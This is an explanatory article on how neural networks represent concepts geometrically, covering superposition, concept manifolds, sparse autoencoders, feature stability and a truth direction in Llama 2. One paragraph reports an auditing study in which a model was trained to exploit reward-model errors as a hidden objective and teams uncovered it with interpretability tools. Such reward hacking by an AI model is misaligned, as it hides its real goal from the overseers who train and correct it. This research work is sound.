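# How neural networks represent concepts geometrically, and what is lost when activations are translated into interpretable features

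## Activations, directions and shapes

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a sequence of layers. Training sets the rules for these computations by adjusting millions or billions of internal weights until the outputs improve, so nobody writes the rules by hand. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers between input and output represent. One of their basic questions is what form a network uses to represent a concept such as a person's age, the colour of an object or the truth of a sentence.

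An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes for one input at one layer. A language model reads text in tokens (words or parts of words) and computes an activation for each token at each layer. Most current language models are transformers, in which researchers usually study the residual stream, a running activation that every layer reads from and adds to. An activation with 4,000 numbers is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. Activations therefore have distances between them, and a set of activations has a shape.

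### Why single neurons are hard to read

The simplest way to interpret activations is to look at one number at a time. In some layers, each number is the output of one artificial neuron, and some neurons are easy to name. For example, early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 contain neurons that respond to curves. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons with one clear meaning seem rare in large language models. Most are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, and in neurons in animal brains.

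In some activation spaces, there is no reason to expect individual numbers to be meaningful. If someone rotated all the word embeddings of a language model (the activations it starts from) and changed the next layer's weights to undo the rotation, every individual number would change but the outputs would stay exactly the same. Elhage and colleagues therefore distinguish spaces that have a privileged basis, where something in the architecture singles out the individual axes, usually a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. Word embeddings have no such basis, and the same argument largely applies to the residual stream. Even in spaces with a privileged basis, concepts often don't line up with the axes.

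### Concepts as directions

If single axes are the wrong unit, other directions may be the right one. The best-known hint came from word embeddings: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen". The step from male to female is then roughly the same arrow wherever one starts. The linear representation hypothesis generalises this to the activations of whole networks. It models an activation as a sum:

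activation = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed direction for one concept, and each s is the strength of that concept in the current input. Any given text, such as a sentence about tax law, involves few of the concepts the model represents, so most strengths are zero.

The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" appeared in five papers up to 2022 and in 447 new ones in 2025 alone, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026). Lee and colleagues also found that the phrase covers different claims. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, that all the features a network uses are directions, but almost nothing could refute the weak version, that some are. Even the evidence from the founding example, word embeddings, depends on the test. GloVe embeddings scored 75% on one set of analogies and below 30% on a larger one. Lee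 and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to name one feature in one model, at one layer and on one set of inputs.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

A space with 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model has information about more things than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular.

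For example, a network can represent three concepts in two dimensions, such as whether a text mentions dogs, taxes or Portugal, by pointing their directions at the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart. The reading for each concept is the dot product of the activation with that concept's direction, which measures how far the activation extends along it. If a text mentions only dogs, at strength 1, the reading for dogs is 1 and the other two readings are −½ each. These false readings, called interference, are removed by a rectifier, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. If a text mentions both dogs and taxes at strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1. The rectifier correctly sets the reading for Portugal to zero, but the other two concepts come out at half strength. The scheme therefore causes little error as long as the concepts seldom occur together.

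Elhage and colleagues found such arrangements in small networks that had to compress artificial features into fewer numbers and then rebuild them. When the features were active all the time, a network with two dimensions kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When there were five equally important features, each active on only 5% of inputs, the network stored all five at the corners of a pentagon. Networks without a rectifier never used superposition. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over from these toy networks to real ones.

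*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves bounds on the number of dimensions needed to store m possible concepts when at most k are active at once. If a simple dot product must recover every concept's strength to within a small error, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough, and not many fewer will do. The number of concepts can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. If any nonlinear method is allowed, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. Doubling the number of active concepts then roughly doubles the dimensions required, whereas it roughly quadruples them for linear reading. Storing concepts linearly is thus a separate property from being able to read them linearly. The direction used to read a concept can also differ from the one that stores it, because a good reading direction for "cat" has to be nearly perpendicular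 to the directions that store other concepts.

### From directions to curved shapes

The formula above gives each concept a single direction, but "linear" need not mean one direction per concept. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) prompted Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, to clarify the term. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah wrote that the earlier definition had mixed up two claims. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, so that features that occur together add up, and a more intense feature is a longer vector in the same direction. Olah considers the second claim the important one, and thinks that most of the field's methods would still work if the first were false.

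Compass headings make the difference concrete. A network could place all headings on a circle in a plane, with north along one direction u and east along a perpendicular direction v:

heading θ = cos θ · u + sin θ · v

The concept now occupies a plane through zero, and no single direction captures it. A heading's vector can still be added to those of other concepts, and a stronger signal for "north-east" can still be a longer vector in the same direction. The representation is therefore linear in Olah's sense, even though it is two-dimensional. Representations that are not linear in that sense would be more disruptive. Lee and colleagues list one candidate from Csordás and colleagues, who found small recurrent networks that encode a token's position in concentric layers, like those of an onion.

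Many concepts have values that vary smoothly, and these are most naturally described as shapes in activation space. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) defines a concept as a space of possible values, such as a line for time or perhaps a cylinder for colour. A network represents the concept if it maps different values to different activations. If the mapping is also continuous, then under mild conditions the activations form a manifold with the same basic form as the concept. An interval of values gives a curve, a circle gives a loop and a rectangle gives a sheet. The manifold may bend and twist, so a concept described by one number, such as temperature, can lie on a curve that spans a flat subspace of five or ten dimensions.

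Olah suggests that neighbouring values on a smooth curve are hard to tell apart because their vectors are nearly parallel, and that a network may bend the curve more than it has to so as to separate them more. If so, a researcher who plots the main two or three dimensions and discards the rest as noise may lose the information that distinguishes neighbouring values.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extend the formula to cover such cases. They write an activation as a sum of points, one from each active concept's manifold. When the manifolds are rays, each point is a strength times a direction, so the linear representation hypothesis is a special case. They offer this as a model to reason with and do not claim that it holds for networks. They write in a footnote that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope", because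 experiments show low-dimensional, curved structure on which activations appear to lie, but whether that structure meets the strict mathematical definition is an open problem. *Capsule Lens* (2026) similarly describes the whole study of neural geometry as resting on "suggestive yet partial evidence".

### Two routes into activation space

Researchers study these structures either by choosing a concept and looking for its form in the activations, or by breaking activations into parts and then trying to work out what each part means.

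In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) measured the shapes of several concepts directly from activations, including the concept of age. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, questions such as "Alice is 7, Bob is 5 years older. How old is Bob?" and recorded the activations at layer 28. They reduced these to 64 dimensions and averaged all the activations whose correct answer was the same age. Each average, called a centroid, cancels much of what differs between the questions and keeps what they share. They then fitted a smooth curve through the centroids and measured the distance between pairs of ages both along the curve and in a straight line. The longer the path along the curve relative to the straight line, the more the curve bends.

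Wurgaft and colleagues compared both distances with the differences between the model's answers. They measured those differences along a second curve, fitted to the probabilities the model gave to each possible age. For ages, distance along the activation curve correlated with these differences at 0.999, and straight-line distance at only 0.36. Part of the higher correlation is to be expected, because both curves pass through the same ages in the same order, so distances along them would tend to grow together anyway. The researchers also ran a stronger test, in which they changed the activations and observed the output.

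The reduction to 64 dimensions used principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a cloud of points spreads out most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining spread, and so on. The first few directions are often enough to plot a useful picture, and the number needed to capture most of the spread gives a rough measure of dimension. PCA can never return more directions than the space has dimensions, so it cannot undo superposition across a whole model. The problem may be milder on inputs that vary only one concept. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the few features active on a narrow set of inputs might be almost perpendicular.

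The direct route also uses probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions trained to predict a concept from activations. People must label the training examples, and their choice of labels can determine the result. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a network that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Linear probes trained to classify pieces as "black" or "white" reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers used the labels "mine" and "yours" instead, accuracy rose to 99%, because the network encoded the board linearly relative to the player whose turn it was.

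The main weakness of the direct route is that it finds only what somebody thought to look for. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods which start from human labels sample only the distinctions that the model shares with us, and leave its other distinctions unexplored.

The translation route fixes a long list of directions, without first choosing a concept, and rewrites every activation as a set of strengths along them. The directions may be neurons or the words of the model's vocabulary, or come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. A person or another model then labels each direction, typically by reading the inputs on which it is strongest. This approach is attractive because it can cover many concepts. By 2024 Anthropic had trained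 a dictionary with 13 million features, but it was far from complete. It contained features for some neighbourhoods of San Francisco, while Claude, the model being studied, could also provide information about small coffee shops there. Olah estimated that at least a hundred times as many features remained to be found.

| | Direct route | Translation route |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A concept that someone has chosen | Activations from a broad range of inputs |
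| Procedure | Vary the concept, average into centroids, measure the shape | Rewrite each activation as strengths along fixed directions |
| Result | Distances, dimension and curvature for one concept | Labels and strengths for up to millions of directions |
| Main weakness | Misses concepts nobody thought of | Leaves the relations between directions unexplained |

Sharkey and colleagues compare the output of a dictionary to a "bag of features", a collection without internal arrangement, although the positions of features relative to each other seem to carry meaning. Bhalla and colleagues observe that if a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations accurately, the strengths of its features must preserve whatever shape was there. But the translation can lose the organisation that would let a person see that shape, because one curve may end up spread over many separately labelled features.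 Bhalla, Wurgaft and their colleagues work largely at Goodfire, an interpretability company whose research programme centres on geometry. Goodfire nevertheless acknowledges in *The World Inside Neural Networks* that sparse autoencoders are valuable for breaking down models at scale without supervision.

### Testing whether the network uses a structure

A clear shape or a convincing label shows how inputs map to activations, but not that later layers use the structure. Lee and colleagues call these the formation and the use of a representation, and complain that the literature often confuses them. PCA, probes and the labels on dictionary features give evidence about formation. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. To learn about use, a researcher has to change the activation and observe the effect.

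Patching does this by transplant. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies all or part of the activation from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. If the copied part carried a person's age, the answer should change to match the second input's age. For a patch confined to one subspace, with P the projection onto that subspace, the new activation is

(activation from input 1 − its P part) + P part of the activation from input 2

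so everything outside the subspace stays as it was. Even this test is open to dispute. Makelov and colleagues have argued that patching subspaces can make a mechanism appear where none exists, and Wu and colleagues contest their findings.

Steering pushes an activation towards a chosen value while the model runs. The usual method adds a fixed vector, such as the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones, scaled to a strength the researcher chooses. This moves the activation in a straight line. If a concept lies on a curve, the researcher can move the activation along the curve instead. Because both paths start and end at the same points, comparing them tests the shape itself.

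Researchers at Goodfire trained a small model to predict the next image of a car rolling about in a valley, and found that the activations for different positions of the car formed a curve. When they moved an activation along the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they took the straight path between two positions, the image became garbled along the way, and where the path crossed another part of the curve, the car jumped to that position. Wurgaft and colleagues saw the same contrast in Llama. As they moved along the curve for letters or ages, the model's answers passed through the neighbouring values in order, while on the straight path the answers skipped values.

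Orderly answers along the curve are good evidence that later layers respond to position on it. Garbled answers off the curve are harder to interpret, because the straight path may pass through activations that ordinary inputs never produce, where a network can behave strangely for reasons unrelated to the concept.

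## Sparse autoencoders and what they assume

Many researchers who translate activations into interpretable features use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which represents each activation as a short list of features and their strengths. An SAE needs no labelled examples, but its design makes assumptions about how concepts are arranged in activation space, and these assumptions affect which features it produces.

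### From an activation to labelled features

The first half of an SAE, the encoder, takes an activation x and computes a strength for every feature:

sᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the direction used to read feature i, and bᵢ is an offset that determines how large the reading must be before the feature becomes active. ReLU is the rectifier, which turns negative numbers into zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each strength by the feature's dictionary vector dᵢ and adds up the results, together with a constant vector c:

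x̂ = s₁d₁ + … + sₘdₘ + c

The dictionary usually has many more vectors than the activation has dimensions. For example, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses a dictionary of 4,096 features for the 768-dimensional activations of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and allows 40 to be active at a time.

Training adjusts both halves to reduce a loss, averaged over millions or billions of activations:

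loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(s₁ + … + sₘ)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes the SAE to use few features. The researcher sets its weight, λ. Dictionary vectors have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise the SAE could shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction by making the vectors longer and the strengths smaller. Neither term measures what a feature means or what later layers do with the activation.

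The penalty makes SAEs underestimate feature strengths. If an activation contains a single feature at strength a, the SAE minimises (a − s)² + λs, where s is its estimate of the strength, and this gives s = a − λ/2. TopK SAEs avoid this underestimate by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths for each activation. BatchTopK SAEs apply the limit to a whole batch, so some activations can use more features than others. JumpReLU SAEs give each feature its own threshold, set strengths below it to zero and leave the rest unchanged.

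The trained features have numbers but no names, so a language model usually labels them from texts on which they are active. Researchers then test whether each label predicts where the feature is active in new texts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for all 32,768 features of an SAE, testing each label on 100 texts where the feature was active and 100 where it was not. On a scale from 0 to 1, the labels scored 0.72 on average. The label for a percent-sign feature scored 0.95.

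A high score for a feature's label shows that the feature follows a recognisable pattern in the text, but not that the network learned anything. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a copy of the language model GPT-2 with random weights, and some of the features also received labels with high scores. Even an untrained network passes on patterns from its input, and an SAE can pick them up.

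### What dictionaries have delivered

Researchers have found features for very specific things. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) lists examples from earlier work, including features in language models for the Golden Gate Bridge, sycophantic phrases and Hebrew script. Image models have features for barbers and for the shadows of dogs. In models of proteins, some features correlate with binding sites, the places where a protein attaches to other molecules.

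Researchers can also change features, for example by setting a feature's strength to zero, rebuilding the activation and running the rest of the network on it. Standard benchmarks use this method to test whether removing a few features stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, or removes a language model's knowledge of one subject while keeping the rest.

Anthropic tried features as an auditing tool in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams who did not know this then investigated the model, and three uncovered the hidden objective using methods that included SAEs, behavioural tests and analysis of the training data. Because the teams combined methods, their success does not show how much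 the features contributed.

### The geometry each encoder presumes

All these uses depend on the SAE having a feature for the concept. Hindupur and colleagues argue that each type of encoder can isolate only concepts arranged in a particular way.

Their argument starts from the step that turns raw readings into strengths. In the common SAE types, this step can be described as a projection, which moves a point to the nearest point in some permitted set. Take an SAE with two features and raw readings of (0.9, −0.4). A ReLU encoder permits only strengths of zero or more, and the nearest permitted point is (0.9, 0). A TopK encoder with k = 1 also requires that at most one strength is above zero, so it would move (0.9, 0.4) to (0.9, 0) as well. (JumpReLU combines a rectifier with a separate on/off step, which is itself a projection.)

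The permitted set determines the region of activation space in which each feature is active. A ReLU feature is active wherever wᵢ · x + bᵢ is above zero, which is one side of a flat boundary, so it can be specific to one concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. In a TopK SAE, a feature is active only when its value is among the k largest, so the regions have more complicated shapes, but k is the same for every activation. A TopK SAE therefore suits concepts that differ in angle and all need the same number of dimensions.

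| Encoder | Permitted strengths | Arrangement of concepts that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Zero or more | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| JumpReLU | Zero, or above the feature's threshold | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| TopK | Zero or more, with at most k above zero | Concepts differ in angle and have equal dimension |
| SpaDE | Zero or more, adding up to 1 | Concepts lie at a distance from each other |

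Hindupur and colleagues designed the SpaDE encoder to avoid the limits of the other three. It measures the activation's distance to each of a set of learned reference points, whereas the others use dot products with directions.

They compared the four on artificial data in which clusters of points stood for concepts. In one experiment the clusters lay in a plane, some near the origin and some farther out. No flat boundary could separate a concept near the origin from the rest. They scored each feature by F1, which combines the share of a concept's points that activate the feature with the share of all points activating the feature that belong to the concept. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features scored a perfect 1 for a concept farther out but never exceeded 0.5 for one near the origin. SpaDE scored 1 on both.

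In another experiment, five clusters had 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs could explain 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension; the six-dimensional cluster needed k = 8. A k large enough for the biggest cluster is far more than the smallest one needs. The other encoders adjusted the number of active features to each cluster.

These experiments show that the limits are real, but not how often they matter in practice. Every point belonged to exactly one concept, whereas an activation in a language model combines many. Flat boundaries are also much easier to find in a space with thousands of dimensions than in a plane. The researchers found some of the same differences in DINOv2, an image model from Meta. When they trained SAEs with 200 features on images from ten classes, SpaDE's features were the most specific, with perfect scores for four classes,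 including French horns and English springer spaniels. They do not claim SpaDE is the best choice in general, and warn that it can divide a concept too finely.

An SAE may also still represent a concept through several features when the best single feature scores low. A concept that needs more than one direction requires several features.

### One circle, many dictionaries

Compass headings on a circle, the example from the previous section, show what happens to such a concept. Suppose a dictionary has three vectors for headings, at 0°, 120° and 240°. A heading of 60° is exactly the sum of the first two, each at strength 1, because each reaches halfway towards it (cos 60° = ½) and their sideways parts cancel. Any other heading θ between 0° and 120° needs the strengths

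s₁ = sin(120° − θ) / sin 120° and s₂ = sin θ / sin 120°

The same works between the other pairs, so three vectors can rebuild every heading exactly with at most two active at once. Rotating all three vectors together by 10° or 50° keeps the reconstruction exact. Infinitely many dictionaries therefore have zero reconstruction error, and each would lead to different labels.

The sparsity penalty narrows the choice by favouring more features, even though three already rebuild the circle perfectly. With three evenly spaced vectors, the strengths add up to 2 at 60°, midway between two neighbours. With n vectors, the sum at the midpoint is 1/cos(180°/n), which is only 1.11 for seven. Averaged over the whole circle, the sum falls from 1.65 with three vectors to 1.07 with seven. It can never be below 1, because vectors of length 1 cannot reach a point at distance 1 with less total strength. The penalty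 does not determine the rotation of the vectors if all headings are equally common, but if some are more common, it favours vectors that point straight at them.

TopK SAEs have no such penalty, and they gain nothing from extra vectors when two features are active per heading. Extra vectors do help when only one is active, because a single vector can match only the part of the heading that lies along it. With three vectors to choose from, the SAE loses 29% of the squared length on average, and with seven it loses just under 6.5%. The k active features also have to cover everything else in the activation, so an SAE that uses only one feature for the heading has more left for other concepts.

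Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, tested this by training ReLU SAEs, with a sparsity penalty, on points from a circle. SAEs with more features divided the circle more finely, and the loss kept falling slightly until they had dozens of features. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs no longer divided the circle this way and the loss levelled off early. Michaud and colleagues do not know which case is closer to real networks. If SAEs trained on real networks do keep dividing curves more finely, common curves could use up features that rarer concepts need.

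Something similar happens in real dictionaries. When researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations, several more specific features often replace one feature of the smaller SAE, which is called feature splitting. A common explanation is that broad concepts contain narrower ones, as "dog" contains "poodle", and a larger dictionary has room for them. (A broad feature can also stop responding where a narrower one is active, which is called absorption.) But the circle shows that splitting can happen without narrower concepts. There is no natural boundary between headings of 20° and 70°, and the number of features depends on the dictionary's size and the form of the sparsity rule.

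### What a list of features leaves out

*SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that an SAE's description of activations would be incomplete even if the SAE rebuilt every activation perfectly and every feature had an accurate label. The post proposes a test of understanding in which one person describes an activation space and another has to use that description to build a space that works the same way.

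Dictionary vectors are not arranged at random. The features for the days of the week lie on a circle in the right order, and two-dimensional maps of whole dictionaries show related features grouped together. Superposition alone doesn't explain this structure, because it only requires directions that are close enough to perpendicular to keep features apart. Someone given a list of features and when they are active, perhaps with the correlations between them, could rebuild the space using any nearly perpendicular arrangement, but the structure would be lost. Sending the dictionary vectors themselves would preserve it, but a huge table of numbers explains no more than the weights of the original network.

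In the compass example, a list might contain "north", "east-south-east" and "west-south-west". A reader couldn't tell from the list alone that the first two, when active at equal strength, mean a heading of 60°, because that depends on the angle between their vectors.

Apollo Research considers several ways to fill the gap. Each arrangement might need its own explanation, or a theory of positions might be added to superposition. Apollo Research also gives substantial weight to a more radical possibility, that a new theory will replace superposition and explain why SAEs work as well as they do. For example, if a network placed sentences according to their meaning, a sentence about blue boats would be close to sentences about other blue things and to sentences about other boats. An SAE might turn these clusters into features, although the clusters would only be a consequence of how the space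 was organised.

The post also points out that training data contain much more structure than a model uses, and that an interpretability method can pick up structure the model doesn't use. The circle of weekdays therefore still needs a causal test to show whether the model uses it.

### Two runs, two dictionaries

Training an SAE starts from random weights, so researchers can check its features by training it again from different ones. If the features were the network's own units, they should appear in the second run too.

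Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same activations of Pythia-160M, in the same order. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so that the total similarity was as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if pairing by encoder vectors and pairing by dictionary vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. That is an angle of at most about 46°, which is a meaningful match in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where random directions are nearly perpendicular.

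Paulo and Belrose found that separate SAE training runs shared only 42% of their features, and only 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. When they compared nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries had a smaller share of features in common, and longer training increased that share. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One, with a label score of 0.87, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature matched to it in another run responded to characters inside longer words, often in other languages. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

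An SAE can reconstruct activations well and still learn features that another training run does not reproduce. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Training on 25 million activations gave almost as good a reconstruction as training on 500 million. But under a strict matching rule, only 2% of the features from the run with 5 million activations matched features from the largest run, compared with 29% from the run with 50 million.

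Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on a fraction of the data will eventually find the same features as one trained on all of it, if four conditions hold. Both runs must have the same objective, the samples must represent the data well, training must approach the best solution, and all the best solutions must contain the same features. The circle with three vectors violates the last condition, called identifiability. Every rotation of the vectors is equally good, so more data would not help.

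Gerasimov and colleagues found signs that this kind of ambiguity explains much of the disagreement. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, each with 16,384 features, and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other runs, again requiring a similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of the features were what they call stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Agreement was higher than in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, but the models, settings and matching rules differed.

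The unstable features were active less often and mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words. They also mattered less for reconstruction and for GPT-2's predictions. Even removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to compensate for their rarity, did less damage. But within each run the unstable features were concentrated in a subspace, and the main directions of that subspace in one run fitted the unstable features of other runs almost as well as their own. The unstable features from different runs therefore covered much the same region of activation space but divided it differently.

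To show that this mechanism can work, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in random directions, and the other twenty lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the eighty almost perfectly in every run. The features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the original twenty poorly.

The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than this example might suggest. By the researchers' measure of effective dimension, the unstable features took up about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Agreement between two runs is less surprising for a region that large than for a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they have not shown that every unstable feature arises this way. The test can also miss disagreement. In the compass example, two sets of seven vectors count as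 matching however they are rotated, because every vector is within 26° of one in the other set.

Feature stability depends heavily on the type of SAE. In the GPT-2 experiments, ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty had almost no unstable features (0.3%, with 62 features active on average), but they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs with 64 active features. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more repeatable. Part of the reason may be that a penalty on summed activation strength can distinguish between rotations that a limit on the number of active features cannot. However, Song and colleagues (2025) found TopK SAEs more consistent, and the disagreement is unresolved.

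### Attempts to make dictionaries repeatable

One remedy for unstable features is to combine several training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates and used those that reappeared most often as the starting point for a new SAE. After brief training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. The method requires training several SAEs first, and it favours concepts with a single best set of directions, since concepts whose directions change from run to run would tend to drop out. During the final training, some features moved back towards less repeatable directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

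Even two SAEs with identical dictionaries can describe the same activation differently. With seven vectors on the compass circle, a heading midway between two neighbours can be rebuilt from those neighbours at strength 0.55 each, or from the next vectors out at strength 2.25 each. Both descriptions are exact and use two features. Nelson and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can arise in general, and therefore define an SAE as identifiable only if separate runs give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same strengths, apart from the order and sign of the features. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, matched dictionary vectors had an average similarity of 0.81, but the sets of features that two runs activated on the same input had an overlap of only 0.40 (the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one).

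Nelson and colleagues tried three changes. They allowed negative strengths, so that one vector could represent two opposite directions. They added a penalty to keep vectors that are active together nearly perpendicular. They also replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its answer over five steps, because a single step is often too simple to find the best strengths. On artificial data with randomly chosen true features, the three changes together raised the overlap from 0.11 to nearly 1. On Pythia, negative strengths alone raised it from 0.40 to 0.63, but adding the penalty reduced it to 0.53, and then adding the five-step encoder reduced it further to 0.38. This last version had the most accurate reconstructions but the least repeatable descriptions. They suspect that the remaining problem lies in training.

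The archetypal SAE, which Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025, requires each dictionary vector to be a weighted average of fixed reference points, the centres of clusters in the activations. A relaxed version allows small departures. Fel and colleagues reported much better agreement between training runs, which they attributed to the restriction.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, dispute that explanation. In the original experiments, every archetypal run started from the same dictionary, the cluster centres, while ordinary SAEs started from different random dictionaries. The archetypal runs agreed perfectly before training began, so their agreement at the end did not show that they had converged. To separate the effect of the starting dictionary from that of the restriction, Brzozowski and Chung trained an archetypal SAE without the restriction and an ordinary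 SAE that started from the cluster centres. They measured the distance between the dictionaries of two runs, where 0 means identical, and the share of variance that the SAE explained.

| SAE | Distance, DINOv2 | Variance explained, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia | Variance explained, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
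| Archetypal without the restriction | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |
| Ordinary, started from cluster centres | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The last two rows are identical because the two SAEs are mathematically the same. Both were more consistent between runs than the full archetypal SAE, so the shared start was enough to produce the effect, and the restriction made consistency worse. Brzozowski and Chung also tested archetypal SAEs with different random starts on Pythia. After 50 million tokens, the distance between runs had fallen from about 0.88 to 0.35, while ordinary SAEs had reached 0.17.

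They also found that the measurement can overstate similarity. If the average activation is far from zero, the cluster centres all point in roughly the same direction, whatever they represent. In Pythia, subtracting the average activation reduced the centres' average cosine similarity from 0.36 to almost zero. Brzozowski and Chung made this correction in their own comparisons. They tested only images from a single class (rabbits) and one layer of one language model, and did not search for the best settings, so the restriction might still improve agreement elsewhere.

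## True and false statements: a concept read along a line

Truth is a convenient concept to study because a plain factual statement is either true or false, and people can easily label thousands of examples. A single line, the simplest geometry in activation space, may be enough to represent both values. Researchers also look for this line because language models sometimes output falsehoods even though their activations carry the correct information, and a reliable way to read truth from the activations could reveal those cases.

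### Subtracting two averages

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for the line in Llama 2 models, using short statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They first used patching to find which activations mattered. Their prompt gave two statements labelled TRUE and FALSE, then "The city of Chicago is in Canada" for the model to label. They ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago and copied its activations into the original run, one at a time. Copying the activation at the city's name pushed the answer towards TRUE, as expected, but so did copying those at the end of the statement, including its full stop. Marks and Tegmark concluded that these positions probably hold information about the whole statement.

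They recorded the activation at the full stop for many statements and subtracted one average from the other:

v = average over true statements − average over false statements

If the true and false statements cover similar cities and countries, most other differences cancel, and v is roughly the step from false to true.

To test whether the model uses this step, they applied it to statements on another subject, the meanings of Spanish words. They added v to the activations of false statements, subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured how far the model's labels moved. A score of 0 means no effect, and a score of 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labelled true ones, or the reverse. They compared v with the direction from logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe.

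| Source of the direction | Method | 13B model, false to true | 13B model, true to false | 70B model, false to true | 70B model, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| City statements | Difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| City statements and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
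| City statements and their negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13B model, the difference of averages moved the labels far more than logistic regression did, although both methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well. The gap was much smaller in the 70B model.

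The dataset in the last two rows contains text that makes no factual claims and ends in either a likely or an unlikely token. Its difference of averages still changed many labels, perhaps because true statements about Spanish words are also the likely ones (the correlation is 0.95). An effective push therefore doesn't prove that the vector stands for truth. Other results suggest that the models represent more than likelihood. For instance, after "The city of Paris is not in", the 70B model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. Probes trained on likelihood also did worse than chance on datasets where likely text tends to be false. But Marks and Tegmark could not separate truth from closely related properties such as "commonly believed".

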